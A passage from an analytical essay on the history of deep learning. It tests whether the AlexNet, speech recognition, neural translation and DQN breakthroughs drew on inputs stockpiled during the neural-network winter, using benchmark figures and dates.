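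The paper's abstract compares AlexNet's error rate of 15.3 percent with the runner-up's 26.2 percent. The 16.4 percent figure is the fairer measure of what the method achieved, and Russakovsky and colleagues use it in their history of the contest. Two other figures are error rates on the 2010 test images, the only ones with public labels. The full text reports that a single AlexNet got 17.0 percent of these wrong. The abstract on the conference's website (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives 18.9 percent, apparently from an earlier version of the network.

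Like the winners of the first two contests, the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used hand-designed features, such as the directions in which brightness changes. The gap was far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Russakovsky and colleagues give 99.9 percent confidence intervals for the error rate of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for Toronto and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for Tokyo. An analysis by ImageNet found that Toronto also did better on nearly all of the categories. In a second task, marking where the object was, Toronto's error rate was 34.2 percent and the next team's was 50.0 percent.

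### How many years of progress the jump was worth

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's result with the earlier rate of progress in the ImageNet contest. The lowest error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, to 25.8 percent, and by another 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was about 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

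Percentage points may be the wrong scale for error, because going from 2 to 1 percent is much harder than going from 50 to 49 percent. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which treats every halving as equal progress, and with the reciprocal of the error, which gives even more credit to improvements at low error rates. The rounded answers for the three scales are 3, 4 and 6 years.

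These inputs match the figures in Russakovsky and colleagues, but the organisers changed 90 of the 1,000 categories in 2012, after other changes in 2011. These changes do not affect results on the 2010 test images, on which the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2 percent, the best later method before AlexNet had 25.7 percent, and a single AlexNet had 17.0 percent.

| Scale | Progress in the second year as a multiple of the first | Extra years | Extra years on the 2010 test images |
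|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Logarithm of error | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Reciprocal of error | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

So the changing categories make little difference. The jumps in the last column are a bit smaller partly because that column shows results for one network rather than an average of five.

A much bigger weakness is that the earlier trend has only two data points. Xerox, the 2011 winner, had lowered its error by 7.8 percentage points since the first contest. At that pace, AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement would be only 1.2 years of progress. But the best 2012 system without a neural network was slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If the older methods were improving by only one point a year, as their results from 2010 to 2012 suggest, AlexNet was almost ten years ahead of them. Two years of data are too few to rule out either estimate.

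ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an entry from the National University of Singapore that used only older methods and had an error of 22.4 percent. If those methods had kept improving at their average rate from 2010 to 2013, they would have reached AlexNet's 16.4 percent between 2016 and 2018, depending on the scale, which is four to six years after AlexNet. This estimate may be too long, since many of the best teams had stopped relying on the older methods by 2013, but it agrees fairly well with the one from AI Impacts. A jump of three to six years is large for a single contest entry but much shorter than the neural-network winter, so it doesn't support the idea that everything the field missed during the winter came back at once.

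### The takeover, 2012 to 2014

In the 2012 ImageNet competition, only 2 of the 16 classification entries used a deep neural network, and both came from Toronto. A year later, 16 of the 18 teams used convolutional networks, which appeared in about 50 of the 59 entries. In 2014, nearly all of the 22 teams that trained only on the supplied images used them.

The researchers who switched to convolutional networks had often lost to AlexNet. Oxford and Amsterdam entered support vector machines in the 2012 ImageNet competition and had errors of 27.0 and 29.6 percent. In 2013 both entered convolutional networks and beat AlexNet's result, with errors of 15.2 and 14.3 percent. Oxford combined its network with an improved version of its older method, which worked better than either alone. A University of Tokyo team used hand-designed features for another year and had an error of 24.4 percent.

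Public software made the switch easier. Krizhevsky and colleagues released their program for running convolutional networks on GPUs, and at least two of the 2013 teams built on it. A group at Berkeley published its own close copy of AlexNet. Researchers could evidently learn the method within a year, but many could not yet use it as well as its inventors. Of the 16 teams with convolutional networks, 7 had higher error rates than AlexNet's 16.4 percent, and one of those 7 did no better than the 2012 runner-up. The Berkeley copy had an error rate of 19.2 percent, partly because it was a single network and lacked the random colour changes.

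Detection, the task of finding every object in a picture, took a year longer. A team from Amsterdam won the first detection contest, in 2013, with hand-designed features, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the detection scores. It scored 22.6 out of 100 on a measure that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms. Google won in 2014 with a convolutional network and a score of 43.9. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that a larger training set and extra images from the classification task each contributed about 1 to 4 points, so most of the improvement came from better methods.

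### Errors kept falling

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the previous year (points) | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

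AlexNet's improvement was the largest in percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each cut a larger share of the previous winner's errors than AlexNet had. Errors fell by about 40 percent a year from 2012 to 2015.

This matters for the third test because using up an idle stock would produce a single jump, but here the faster rate continued for three more years. More training images cannot explain this, because the classification contest used the same ones from 2012 to 2014. An increase in the number of researchers probably explains at least part of it. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, compared with 21 in the three years before 2013 combined. AlexNet's success brought in new researchers, who were therefore not part of a stock left over from the winter.

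Falling error rates also brought the winners up to human performance. Five untrained people who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) had a median error of 19 percent, with a range from 11 to 26 percent. AlexNet was already better than that median. The best trained person, who had practised on several hundred images, had an error of 5.1 percent, and ResNet beat that in 2015. The comparison with ResNet is narrow, since it rests on one person and 1,500 images. The categories also included 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart without study.

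### AlexNet's recipe and the designs that replaced it

Most of the progress in 2013 came from refining AlexNet. Matthew Zeiler built the winning entry for the company Clarifai. His network had 65 million weights and trained for ten days on one GPU, about as many GPU-days as a single AlexNet, though his GPU may have been faster. He used the same random patches, mirror images and dropout as AlexNet, and chose the layer sizes using a method that displayed which parts of an image made the neurons respond. A single network of this kind had an error of 12.5 percent, compared with AlexNet's 18.2 percent. Andrew Howard, a consultant, reached 13.6 percent mainly by adding more distortions of the images and combining networks that worked at different resolutions.

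GoogLeNet had a new design in which each main building block ran filters of several sizes side by side, and extra layers first reduced the amount of data those filters had to process. This let Google make the network deeper and wider without much more computation. Oxford, which came second in 2014 with an error of 7.3 percent, kept the familiar convolutional layers and rectified linear units but used up to 19 layers of weights, compared with AlexNet's 8. By comparison, a Chinese team that based its classifier on AlexNet's design had an error of 14.4 percent that year.

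Beyond a certain depth, adding layers made networks worse. On CIFAR-10, a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on, so the problem was not a lack of data. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the 2015 paper on ResNet, points out that the deeper network should be able to do at least as well, since one could copy the shallower network and have the additional layers pass their input on unchanged. The training methods of the time could not find that solution.

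ResNet makes it easy for layers to pass their input on unchanged. Each block of layers adds its input to what it computes, so it only has to learn the difference between the input and the desired output. To pass on the number 5, an ordinary block has to learn weights that reproduce 5, whereas a ResNet block only has to compute 0, which is then added to the 5. The direct connection also carries gradients backwards without shrinking them. In *Deep Residual Learning*, the slides of their contest talk, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) report that 152-layer networks won the classification contest and that their team also came first in four other competitions on detecting, locating and outlining objects.

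The winning error rate fell by 12.8 percentage points from 2012 to 2015. If everything up to 2013 counts as refinement of AlexNet's method, refinement accounts for about 4.7 of those points and new designs account for the rest. Oxford's 2014 network was arguably a much deeper AlexNet, and counting it as refinement raises refinement's share to about 9 points. In either case, ResNet depended on an idea that the 2012 contestants did not have, so at least some of the later progress came from new research rather than from inputs built up during the AI winter.

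### Could a neural network have won earlier?

The parts of AlexNet became available over more than two decades.

| Input | Available from | Years before the 2012 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 |
| CUDA, for programming graphics chips | 2007 | 5 |
| First version of ImageNet | 2009 | 3 |
| Contest images in 1,000 categories | 2010 | 2 |
| Rectified linear units in Hinton's group | 2010 | 2 |
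| Dropout | 2012 | less than 1 |

Before 2007, researchers lacked both the chips and the images. Rob Fergus of New York University told an Nvidia conference that GPUs let his team build image-recognition models 50 times faster than CPUs alone, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They’re Seeing*. Nvidia sells GPUs, but the figure is within the 10-to-70-fold range that earlier measurements support. Training AlexNet took 10 to 12 GPU-days, so at Fergus's ratio one CPU would have needed about a year and a half.

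A team starting in 2009 would have had the images and CUDA, but its graphics cards would have been two to three times slower than the next generation, judging by the Lugano group's program. The team would also have lacked rectified linear units and dropout. Training could have taken up to six times longer without rectified linear units, though the absence of dropout would have halved the time. With these adjustments, AlexNet's five to six days of training become one to two months per network. A determined laboratory could have managed that, but ten trial runs in a row would have taken most of a year or longer. Cards with less memory would also have forced the team to build a smaller network or use more cards.

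An attempt in 2010 looks much more realistic. Graphics cards had become faster, Hinton's group had published rectified linear units, and the contest offered a convenient set of images. Training one network without dropout might have taken less than a week. On the 2010 test images, AlexNet was 11.2 percentage points more accurate than that year's winner. Losing the second card, response normalisation and overlapping pooling would have reduced that lead by about 2.7 points. A neural network could have lost another 8 points from the lack of dropout and still won. Whether it would have lost more is uncertain, because Krizhevsky and colleagues say only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout. A smaller network with more distorted images might have reduced the overfitting.

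In their 2017 epilogue to the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit ImageNet with supplying "the essential missing ingredient". A lack of data could explain the delay until 2009 or 2010, but not the absence of deep networks from the first two ImageNet contests. Many groups were interested in the data, since the 2012 contest had 107 registrations, according to ImageNet's slides.

Dropout was the last component to be developed, and it may have determined the size of AlexNet's winning margin. The other likely reason for the delay is that few people had both the skill and the motivation to try. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that in about 2012 the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

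A network could therefore plausibly have won in 2010 at the earliest, though 2011 is somewhat more likely. By the second test, the combination of chips and labelled images went unused for two or three years at most, which fits the weak claim much better than the strong one. If someone had entered a good network in 2010, the breakthrough would have come two years sooner, but the network would probably have won by a smaller margin and been less convincing to other researchers.

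## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Speech recognition switched to neural networks before computer vision did. Microsoft put them into a commercial product in June 2012 and Google announced them for Android phones that August, both before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn. ImageNet therefore can't have started the revival in speech. Like AlexNet, though, the first successful speech networks of this period came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and ran on GPUs.

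### Hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures

Speech recognisers in the 2000s split audio into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart. They described each frame with a few dozen numbers, then searched for the words most likely to have produced the whole sequence.

Hidden Markov models handle differences in speaking speed. They represent each basic sound, or phone, as a chain of states, usually three, so the word "cat", which has three phones, has nine states. With each new frame, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so a drawn-out vowel takes up more frames. The states are called "hidden" because the recogniser must infer them from the sound.

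The "a" in "cat" also sounds different from the "a" in "man". Better systems therefore had separate states for each triphone, the combination of a phone and its two neighbours, and merged the states for similar sounds. One Microsoft system covered 53,000 triphones with 761 merged states.

Each state had a Gaussian mixture model that estimated how well a frame of audio fitted it. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and a mixture adds up several, often a few dozen, to cover the different forms a sound can take. The recogniser combined these scores with those from a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, and searched for the word sequence with the best combined score.

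The neural network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It takes a frame and its neighbours, often 11 frames in total, and gives a probability for each state. The rest of the system needs the probability of the sound given the state, so the program divides each output by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives a frame a 40 percent chance of being silence and a 20 percent chance of being the middle of an "s". If silence makes up 20 percent of the training frames and that "s" state 2 percent, the scores are 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 and 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10, so the frame fits the "s" better.

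Researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM explained the advantage of this change in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). The usual Gaussian mixtures work well only if the numbers describing the sound are largely unrelated. Neighbouring frames are closely related, so the mixtures gain little from them, while a neural network can use them freely.

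### Why the hybrids of 1990 did not win

Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard had already combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model in 1990. Such hybrids came close to the best results of the decade, according to *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020). But they typically had a single hidden layer, and most early ones predicted each phone without regard to the neighbouring phones.

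*Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), Google's first work with the new networks, gives several reasons why Gaussian mixtures overtook the hybrids. The mixtures took less computation to train, and programmers could easily divide the work among many computers, so they could build larger models from more recordings. The mixtures could also adapt to individual speakers, and researchers found better ways to train them.

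Software and habit also mattered. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) recount in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that, around 1999, speech researchers wanted to use advances in hidden Markov models directly, without developing equivalent tools for neural networks. Many groups then used neural networks only to compute extra inputs for the Gaussian mixtures. Some groups trained these networks on more than 1,000 hours of speech, so neural networks never disappeared from the field during the winter.

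### TIMIT and Bing voice search

*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton (2009), described tests of deeper networks, with up to eight hidden layers, on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences. They trained the networks on 462 speakers, using layer-wise pretraining, and tested them on 24 others. The best network got 23.0 percent of phones wrong, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier result they knew of. Phones are individual speech sounds, so these figures are not comparable with word error rates. On one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070, a pass through the training data took about 5 minutes during pretraining and 13 minutes with backpropagation, so the team could try many designs.

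Deep networks had only a small lead on TIMIT. At about the same time, another group achieved a similar improvement without a deep network by borrowing techniques from larger speech systems. One Gaussian system reached an error rate of 21.7 percent, better than the Toronto network of 2009, though later networks reached 20.5 percent.

George Dahl then took the method to Microsoft as an intern. He and his colleagues trained networks on 24 hours of requests that people had made to Bing's mobile voice search in 2008, such as "Denny's restaurant". The recordings often had noise or music in the background. A network with five hidden layers got 69.6 percent of the requests entirely right, compared with 63.8 percent for the best Gaussian system. Training took about four days on one Nvidia Tesla C1060 GPU and would have taken about three months without it.

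Most of this gain did not depend on depth. On the recordings the team used for tuning, the Gaussian system scored 65.5 percent. A network with one hidden layer scored 59.3 percent when it predicted phone states without context, but 68.1 percent when it predicted the merged triphone states. Five hidden layers raised this to only 70.3 percent. Researchers in the 1990s already had networks with one hidden layer, so part of what they lacked may have been the idea of predicting merged states directly. But a layer of about 2,000 neurons would have been very slow to train on their computers.

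### Switchboard and the joint paper

Dong Yu, one of Dahl's co-authors, presented this work at Microsoft Research Asia in October 2010. Frank Seide, a researcher there, joined him in applying it to Switchboard, a public collection of telephone conversations. In Seide, Li and Yu (2011), *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent with the same 309 hours of training audio. The network chose among 9,304 merged states. Hinton and colleagues give the error rates for several versions:

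| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| Five neighbouring frames added on each side | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| Training labels recomputed | 18.6% |
| Smallest weights removed | 18.5% |

The first three networks had almost the same number of weights, about 44 to 45 million, so size does not explain the seven-layer network's better result. Hinton and colleagues conclude that most of the gain in speech came from neighbouring frames and merged triphone states. That fits the Bing experiment, but on Switchboard the extra layers reduced the error rate by 6.1 percentage points and the neighbouring frames by only 3.7.

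Pretraining contributed less than one point on Switchboard. It seems to have mattered mainly because its early successes persuaded researchers to try deep networks again. Hinton and colleagues found that carefully chosen starting weights saved much of the training time that pretraining did, with less effort.

The joint paper compares neural networks with Gaussian mixtures on five kinds of recording. For Bing, the error rate is the share of whole requests transcribed with a mistake.

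| Recordings | Hours of audio used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with neural network | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice search | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

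Switchboard shows the largest improvement partly because Microsoft compared its network with a fairly simple Gaussian system, which processed each recording once and did not adapt to the speaker. A more elaborate Gaussian system, which was trained on 2,000 hours of audio, adapted to the speaker and processed each recording several times, had an error rate of 18.6 percent. Microsoft's network only equalled this, the best older result, but it was trained on less than a sixth of the audio. IBM compared its network with a much stronger Gaussian system on broadcast news, and the network made only 7 percent fewer errors. Google's result for voice search is more impressive, because its network beat a Gaussian system trained on far more audio.

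### From experiment to product

Microsoft added the networks to its Audio Video Indexing Service in June 2012. The company's announcement, *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012), calls this the first commercial product with deep-network speech recognition and reports 10 to 20 percent fewer errors with about 30 percent less processing time. On 6 August, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) announced that Android's new version, Jelly Bean, used a neural network to recognise speech and made over 20 percent fewer errors.

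| Starting point | Months to Microsoft's product | Months to Google's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT result, 2009 | at least 29 | at least 31 |
| Dahl and colleagues submit the Bing paper, September 2010 | 21 | 23 |
| Microsoft presents the Switchboard result, August 2011 | 9 to 10 | 11 |

The switch was still incomplete in 2012. Google Voice had used Gaussian mixtures to transcribe voicemail since its launch in 2009, and Google announced their replacement only in 2015 (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*).

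The companies deployed neural networks quickly, largely because they could keep most of their existing systems, including the language model and the search for the best sequence of words. Dahl and colleagues found it fairly easy to adapt existing speech software, and Google modified its recognition engine to accept scores from a network.

The old recognisers also produced the training labels. A transcript gives the words in a recording, but the network needs the right state for every 10-millisecond step. A Gaussian system can find these states by matching the known words to the sound. Labels from a more accurate system produced a better network, so a company without a good older recogniser would have found it harder to train a new one.

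The computation needed to run the networks could have been an obstacle, since a network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. One system initially needed 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Storing the weights with less precision and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds on an ordinary CPU. Companies could therefore serve customers without GPUs, although they still needed them to train the networks.

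### Recorded speech as an existing stock

Vanhoucke attributes the change to larger speech databases, more computing power and a better understanding of how to scale the algorithms. Fei-Fei Li named three similar elements for vision, but in speech much of the data was available before the chips, so researchers did not have to build an equivalent of ImageNet.

This stock only partly passes the first test. Companies and public projects collected the recordings for speech recognition, which is a branch of AI, but they collected them for Gaussian systems, so the supply could grow while neural networks were out of favour. These older systems already trained on the recordings, so the stock was an overhang only for neural networks, which were too slow to train on all of it.

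Dahl and colleagues used only 24 hours of audio so they could run more experiments. An earlier Gaussian system for the same task had used 130 hours of transcribed requests and about 2,000 more hours confirmed by users' clicks. Google also had more audio than it could easily use. One pass through its voice-search recordings took about 321 hours on a GPU, so the team began with a third of the recordings. Computing power was therefore the limiting input in both projects.

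"Transcribed audio" is a slightly misleading name for Google's stock, because people had transcribed the test recordings but not most of the training recordings. Google's older recogniser transcribed the rest automatically, and the team kept the transcripts most likely to be right. The older system therefore helped supply the data for the networks that replaced it, at far less cost than paying people to transcribe every recording.

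By the second test, the wait was again short, since the TIMIT experiments came only about two years after CUDA.

### Had speech recognition stalled?

The claim that speech recognition had stalled comes partly from companies with a reason to stress their own success. Microsoft Research (2013) claimed in slides that the research community had made "no improvement for 10+ years" before Microsoft's own work cut the error rate from about 23 percent to under 15 percent. Vanhoucke's "20-year dry-spell" refers to neural networks for speech, not to speech recognition as a whole.

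Microsoft's starting figure is close to the simple Gaussian system's 23.6 percent error rate on a second Switchboard test. The elaborate system, trained on 2,000 hours of audio, had an error rate of 17.1 percent on that test, so the older approach could still be improved with more data and processing. Better training methods also raised the Gaussian system's accuracy on Bing voice search from 60.4 to 63.8 percent. Progress may still have been slow, but these comparisons do not give a yearly trend, so they cannot show how many years of progress the neural networks were worth.

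Microsoft's network had an error rate of 16.1 percent on the second Switchboard test in 2011, and IBM reached 8.0 percent by 2015. The error rate fell by about 16 percent a year, compared with roughly 40 percent a year in the ImageNet contest after AlexNet. IBM used new network designs and better language models, but it also trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Dahl and colleagues had estimated that training on that much audio would take about 50 days on one GPU. At least some of the improvement therefore probably came from recordings that had been available for years, which neural networks could use only as computing power grew.

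## Machine translation and games, 2013 to 2017

Machine translation and game playing switched to neural networks later than speech recognition and computer vision did. Translation researchers already had large collections of text, and the network designs in both fields drew on ideas from the 1980s and 1990s. If stored inputs had been enough, both fields should have switched soon after fast chips became available.

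### Phrase-based translation and its stock of text

In the early 2010s most of the best translation programs were phrase-based. To build one, researchers take a large collection of texts with their translations (parallel text), match up the words, and extract pairs of phrases that often correspond. A phrase here is any run of words, even if it isn't a grammatical unit. *The TALP-UPC System for the WMT Similar Language Task* (2019) describes the other main parts. A reordering model helps put the translated phrases in the right order, and a language model, trained only on text in the target language, favours fluent output. The program searches for the translation with the best combined score.

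WMT, a yearly translation contest, published much of the parallel text. Its English-French collection for 2014 had 850 million words, including 421 million from the United Nations and 61 million from the European Parliament. These bodies translated their documents for their own purposes, so the raw text passes the first test for an overhang. Translation researchers then gathered and matched it for statistical systems, much as speech companies had collected recordings for the older recognisers. The researchers did not control how much text these bodies translated. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, note that the European Parliament stopped having its proceedings translated into all official languages in autumn 2011.

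BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, compares a program's output with a human translation. It calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also appear in the human version. If the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the program wrote "the cat is on the mat", five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, so this nearly correct sentence scores zero. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences at once. Scores range from 0 to 100, with a penalty for output that is too short.

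### The LSTM and sequence-to-sequence learning

AlexNet took images of one size and chose from a fixed list of categories. Sentences vary in length, and a translation may have more or fewer words than the original, in a different order. A recurrent network can handle this by reading one word at a time and passing a list of numbers from each step to the next. But when it reads a 30-word sentence, it acts like a network with 30 layers and has the same problem of vanishing gradients.

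Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM has memory cells that it updates mostly by addition:

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new value)

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each word. If a cell holds 0.9 to record that the subject of the sentence is plural, a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0 keep it at 0.9 until the network reaches the verb. The gradient passes back along the same path without shrinking.

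Seventeen years later, Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, used LSTMs for translation at Google. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers and another to turn that list into French, one word at a time. They trained the two together on 12 million sentence pairs. Five of these pairs of LSTMs combined scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system in the 2014 contest.

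Feeding in the English words in reverse order contributed a lot to this result, raising a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues suspected that this helped because it put the first English words just before the first French ones, which made the connection between them easier to learn. Averaging five networks took five times as much computation and added only about 4 points more.

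### Attention

In the same month, a group that included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal addressed a different problem. A network that compresses every sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers loses details when the sentence is long. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, designed a network that kept a separate list for each source word and learned which lists to use for each word it produced. This method became known as attention.

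One of their examples is "European Economic Area", which in French becomes "zone économique européenne", with the order reversed. Before producing "zone", a small extra network gives each English word a score for relevance. Suppose the scores are 0, 1 and 2. The program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| English word | Score | e to that power | Weight |
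|---|---|---|---|
| European | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Economic | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Area | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

It then averages the three words' lists with these weights, so "Area" has the most influence on the choice of "zone". Every step has a gradient, so backpropagation can train the scoring network along with the rest.

With about five days of training, attention raised the Montreal network's score from 17.8 to 26.8. Longer training brought it to 28.5, well below the phrase-based system's 33.3. Most of that gap came from rare words, since the network's vocabulary contained only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system 35.6, although excluding the other sentences removes some of the hardest cases.

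A single network from Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 BLEU without attention, so attention was not essential for reaching this level. Their network was deeper, had a larger vocabulary and stored the sentence in a much longer vector. More computing power could partly make up for the lack of attention.

### The contests of 2015 and 2016

At WMT, human judges rank the translations, and the organisers treat systems as tied if the difference could be due to chance. In 2015 the University of Montreal entered a neural system in five of the ten translation directions. It tied for first place from English to German but did worse in the other four, coming tenth from Finnish to English. These results fit the supply of text, since the organisers had about 110 million words of German with English translations and only 38 million of Finnish.

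A year later the University of Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight directions. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that they won outright in four (English to and from German and Czech) and tied for first in three more. In the eighth, English to Russian, a system based on hand-written rules won. Edinburgh also entered phrase-based systems in four of the eight directions, and the judges preferred its neural system in all four, so differences between research groups are unlikely to explain the neural systems' success.

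*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* describes networks that used attention and two newer techniques. The networks split rare words into smaller pieces to translate words missing from their vocabulary. They also used back-translation, in which a program translates ordinary news articles into the source language to create extra training pairs. Phrase-based systems had long used such one-language text for their language models. Back-translation was a new idea that let neural networks use this existing stock too.

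The older phrase-based methods were still useful in some cases. Combining phrase-based and neural translation beat the best purely neural system by 1.1 BLEU points from Russian to English, according to *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (2016). For another contest that year, *QCRI Machine Translation Systems for IWSLT 16* (Durrani, Dalvi and colleagues, 2017) reports that neural translation beat the team's strong phrase-based system by 2 points from Arabic to English and by less from English to Arabic.

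### Google's switch

Google began replacing its phrase-based translation system in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers to encode the source text and eight to generate the translation, connected by attention. On the English-French test, a single network scored 39.0 BLEU, only 2 points above the phrase-based record.

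Human raters saw a bigger difference. For each translation direction, they scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
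| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google summarised these results as a 60 percent reduction in translation errors, but the percentage is the neural system's improvement divided by the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators, not a count of errors. The sentences were fairly simple and appeared without context, so the figures probably overstate how close the system came to a professional translator. They are still good evidence that it was much better than the one it replaced. The review *performance trends in ai* (January 2017) left open whether neural translation's progress was real, and anyone looking mainly at BLEU could have been unsure too.

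Wu and colleagues write that neural translation had lagged behind because the networks were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Google's solutions were mostly recent. It split words into pieces with a method it had first developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition, and it penalised translations that skipped source words. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked very poorly beyond eight layers, so the team added direct connections between layers, as in ResNet.

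The computing power was new as well. Training one English-French network took 96 GPUs about six days, or 576 GPU-days. One of Sutskever's networks had taken 80 GPU-days and AlexNet 10 to 12, though all three used different cards. Once trained, Google's system took more than twice as long to run on a GPU as on ordinary processors. For its customers Google used the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip it had designed for neural networks, which was 3.4 times as fast as the ordinary processors. The chip was a product of the deep learning boom, so it cannot have been left over from the neural-network winter.

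At least some of the text had been accumulated earlier. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the contest's, and its phrase-based system had been using this kind of data for years.

### Q-learning, TD-Gammon and Atari

A game-playing program can create its own training data by playing, so it doesn't need a collection like ImageNet. It still needs computing power and a way to learn from rewards that may come long after the moves that earned them.

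Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one such way. The program keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation, and corrects it after every move:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next estimate − old estimate)

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the move earns 1 point, and the best move in the next situation has an estimate of 4. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the new estimate is 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2) = 3.3. A move that earns few points itself can therefore get a high estimate if it leads to a situation where the best move has a high estimate.

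A table of estimates works only for small problems. In a large game, a neural network can estimate values for situations that were not in its training. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in 1992, used a network and a related learning rule to master backgammon by playing against itself. *Discrete-to-Deep Supervised Policy Learning* (2020) calls it the first successful large-scale use of neural networks in reinforcement learning.

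The London company DeepMind combined Q-learning with a deep convolutional network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The program, later known as DQN, received only the screen's pixels and the score. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order tends to fit whatever is happening at the moment. DQN therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay that was also about twenty years old.

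DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games in the first test, and beat a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended it to 49 games. The policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates in his March 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Atari programs were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By the time he wrote, the median program score was well above the human one.

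All the main parts of DQN existed by the mid-1990s except a deep network that could learn from images. In its paper, DeepMind cited the breakthroughs in vision and speech as its motivation. The twenty-year gap after TD-Gammon is therefore partly a result of the neural-network winter, since few people would have tried combining deep networks with reinforcement learning while such networks were out of favour.

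### Computer Go before AlphaGo

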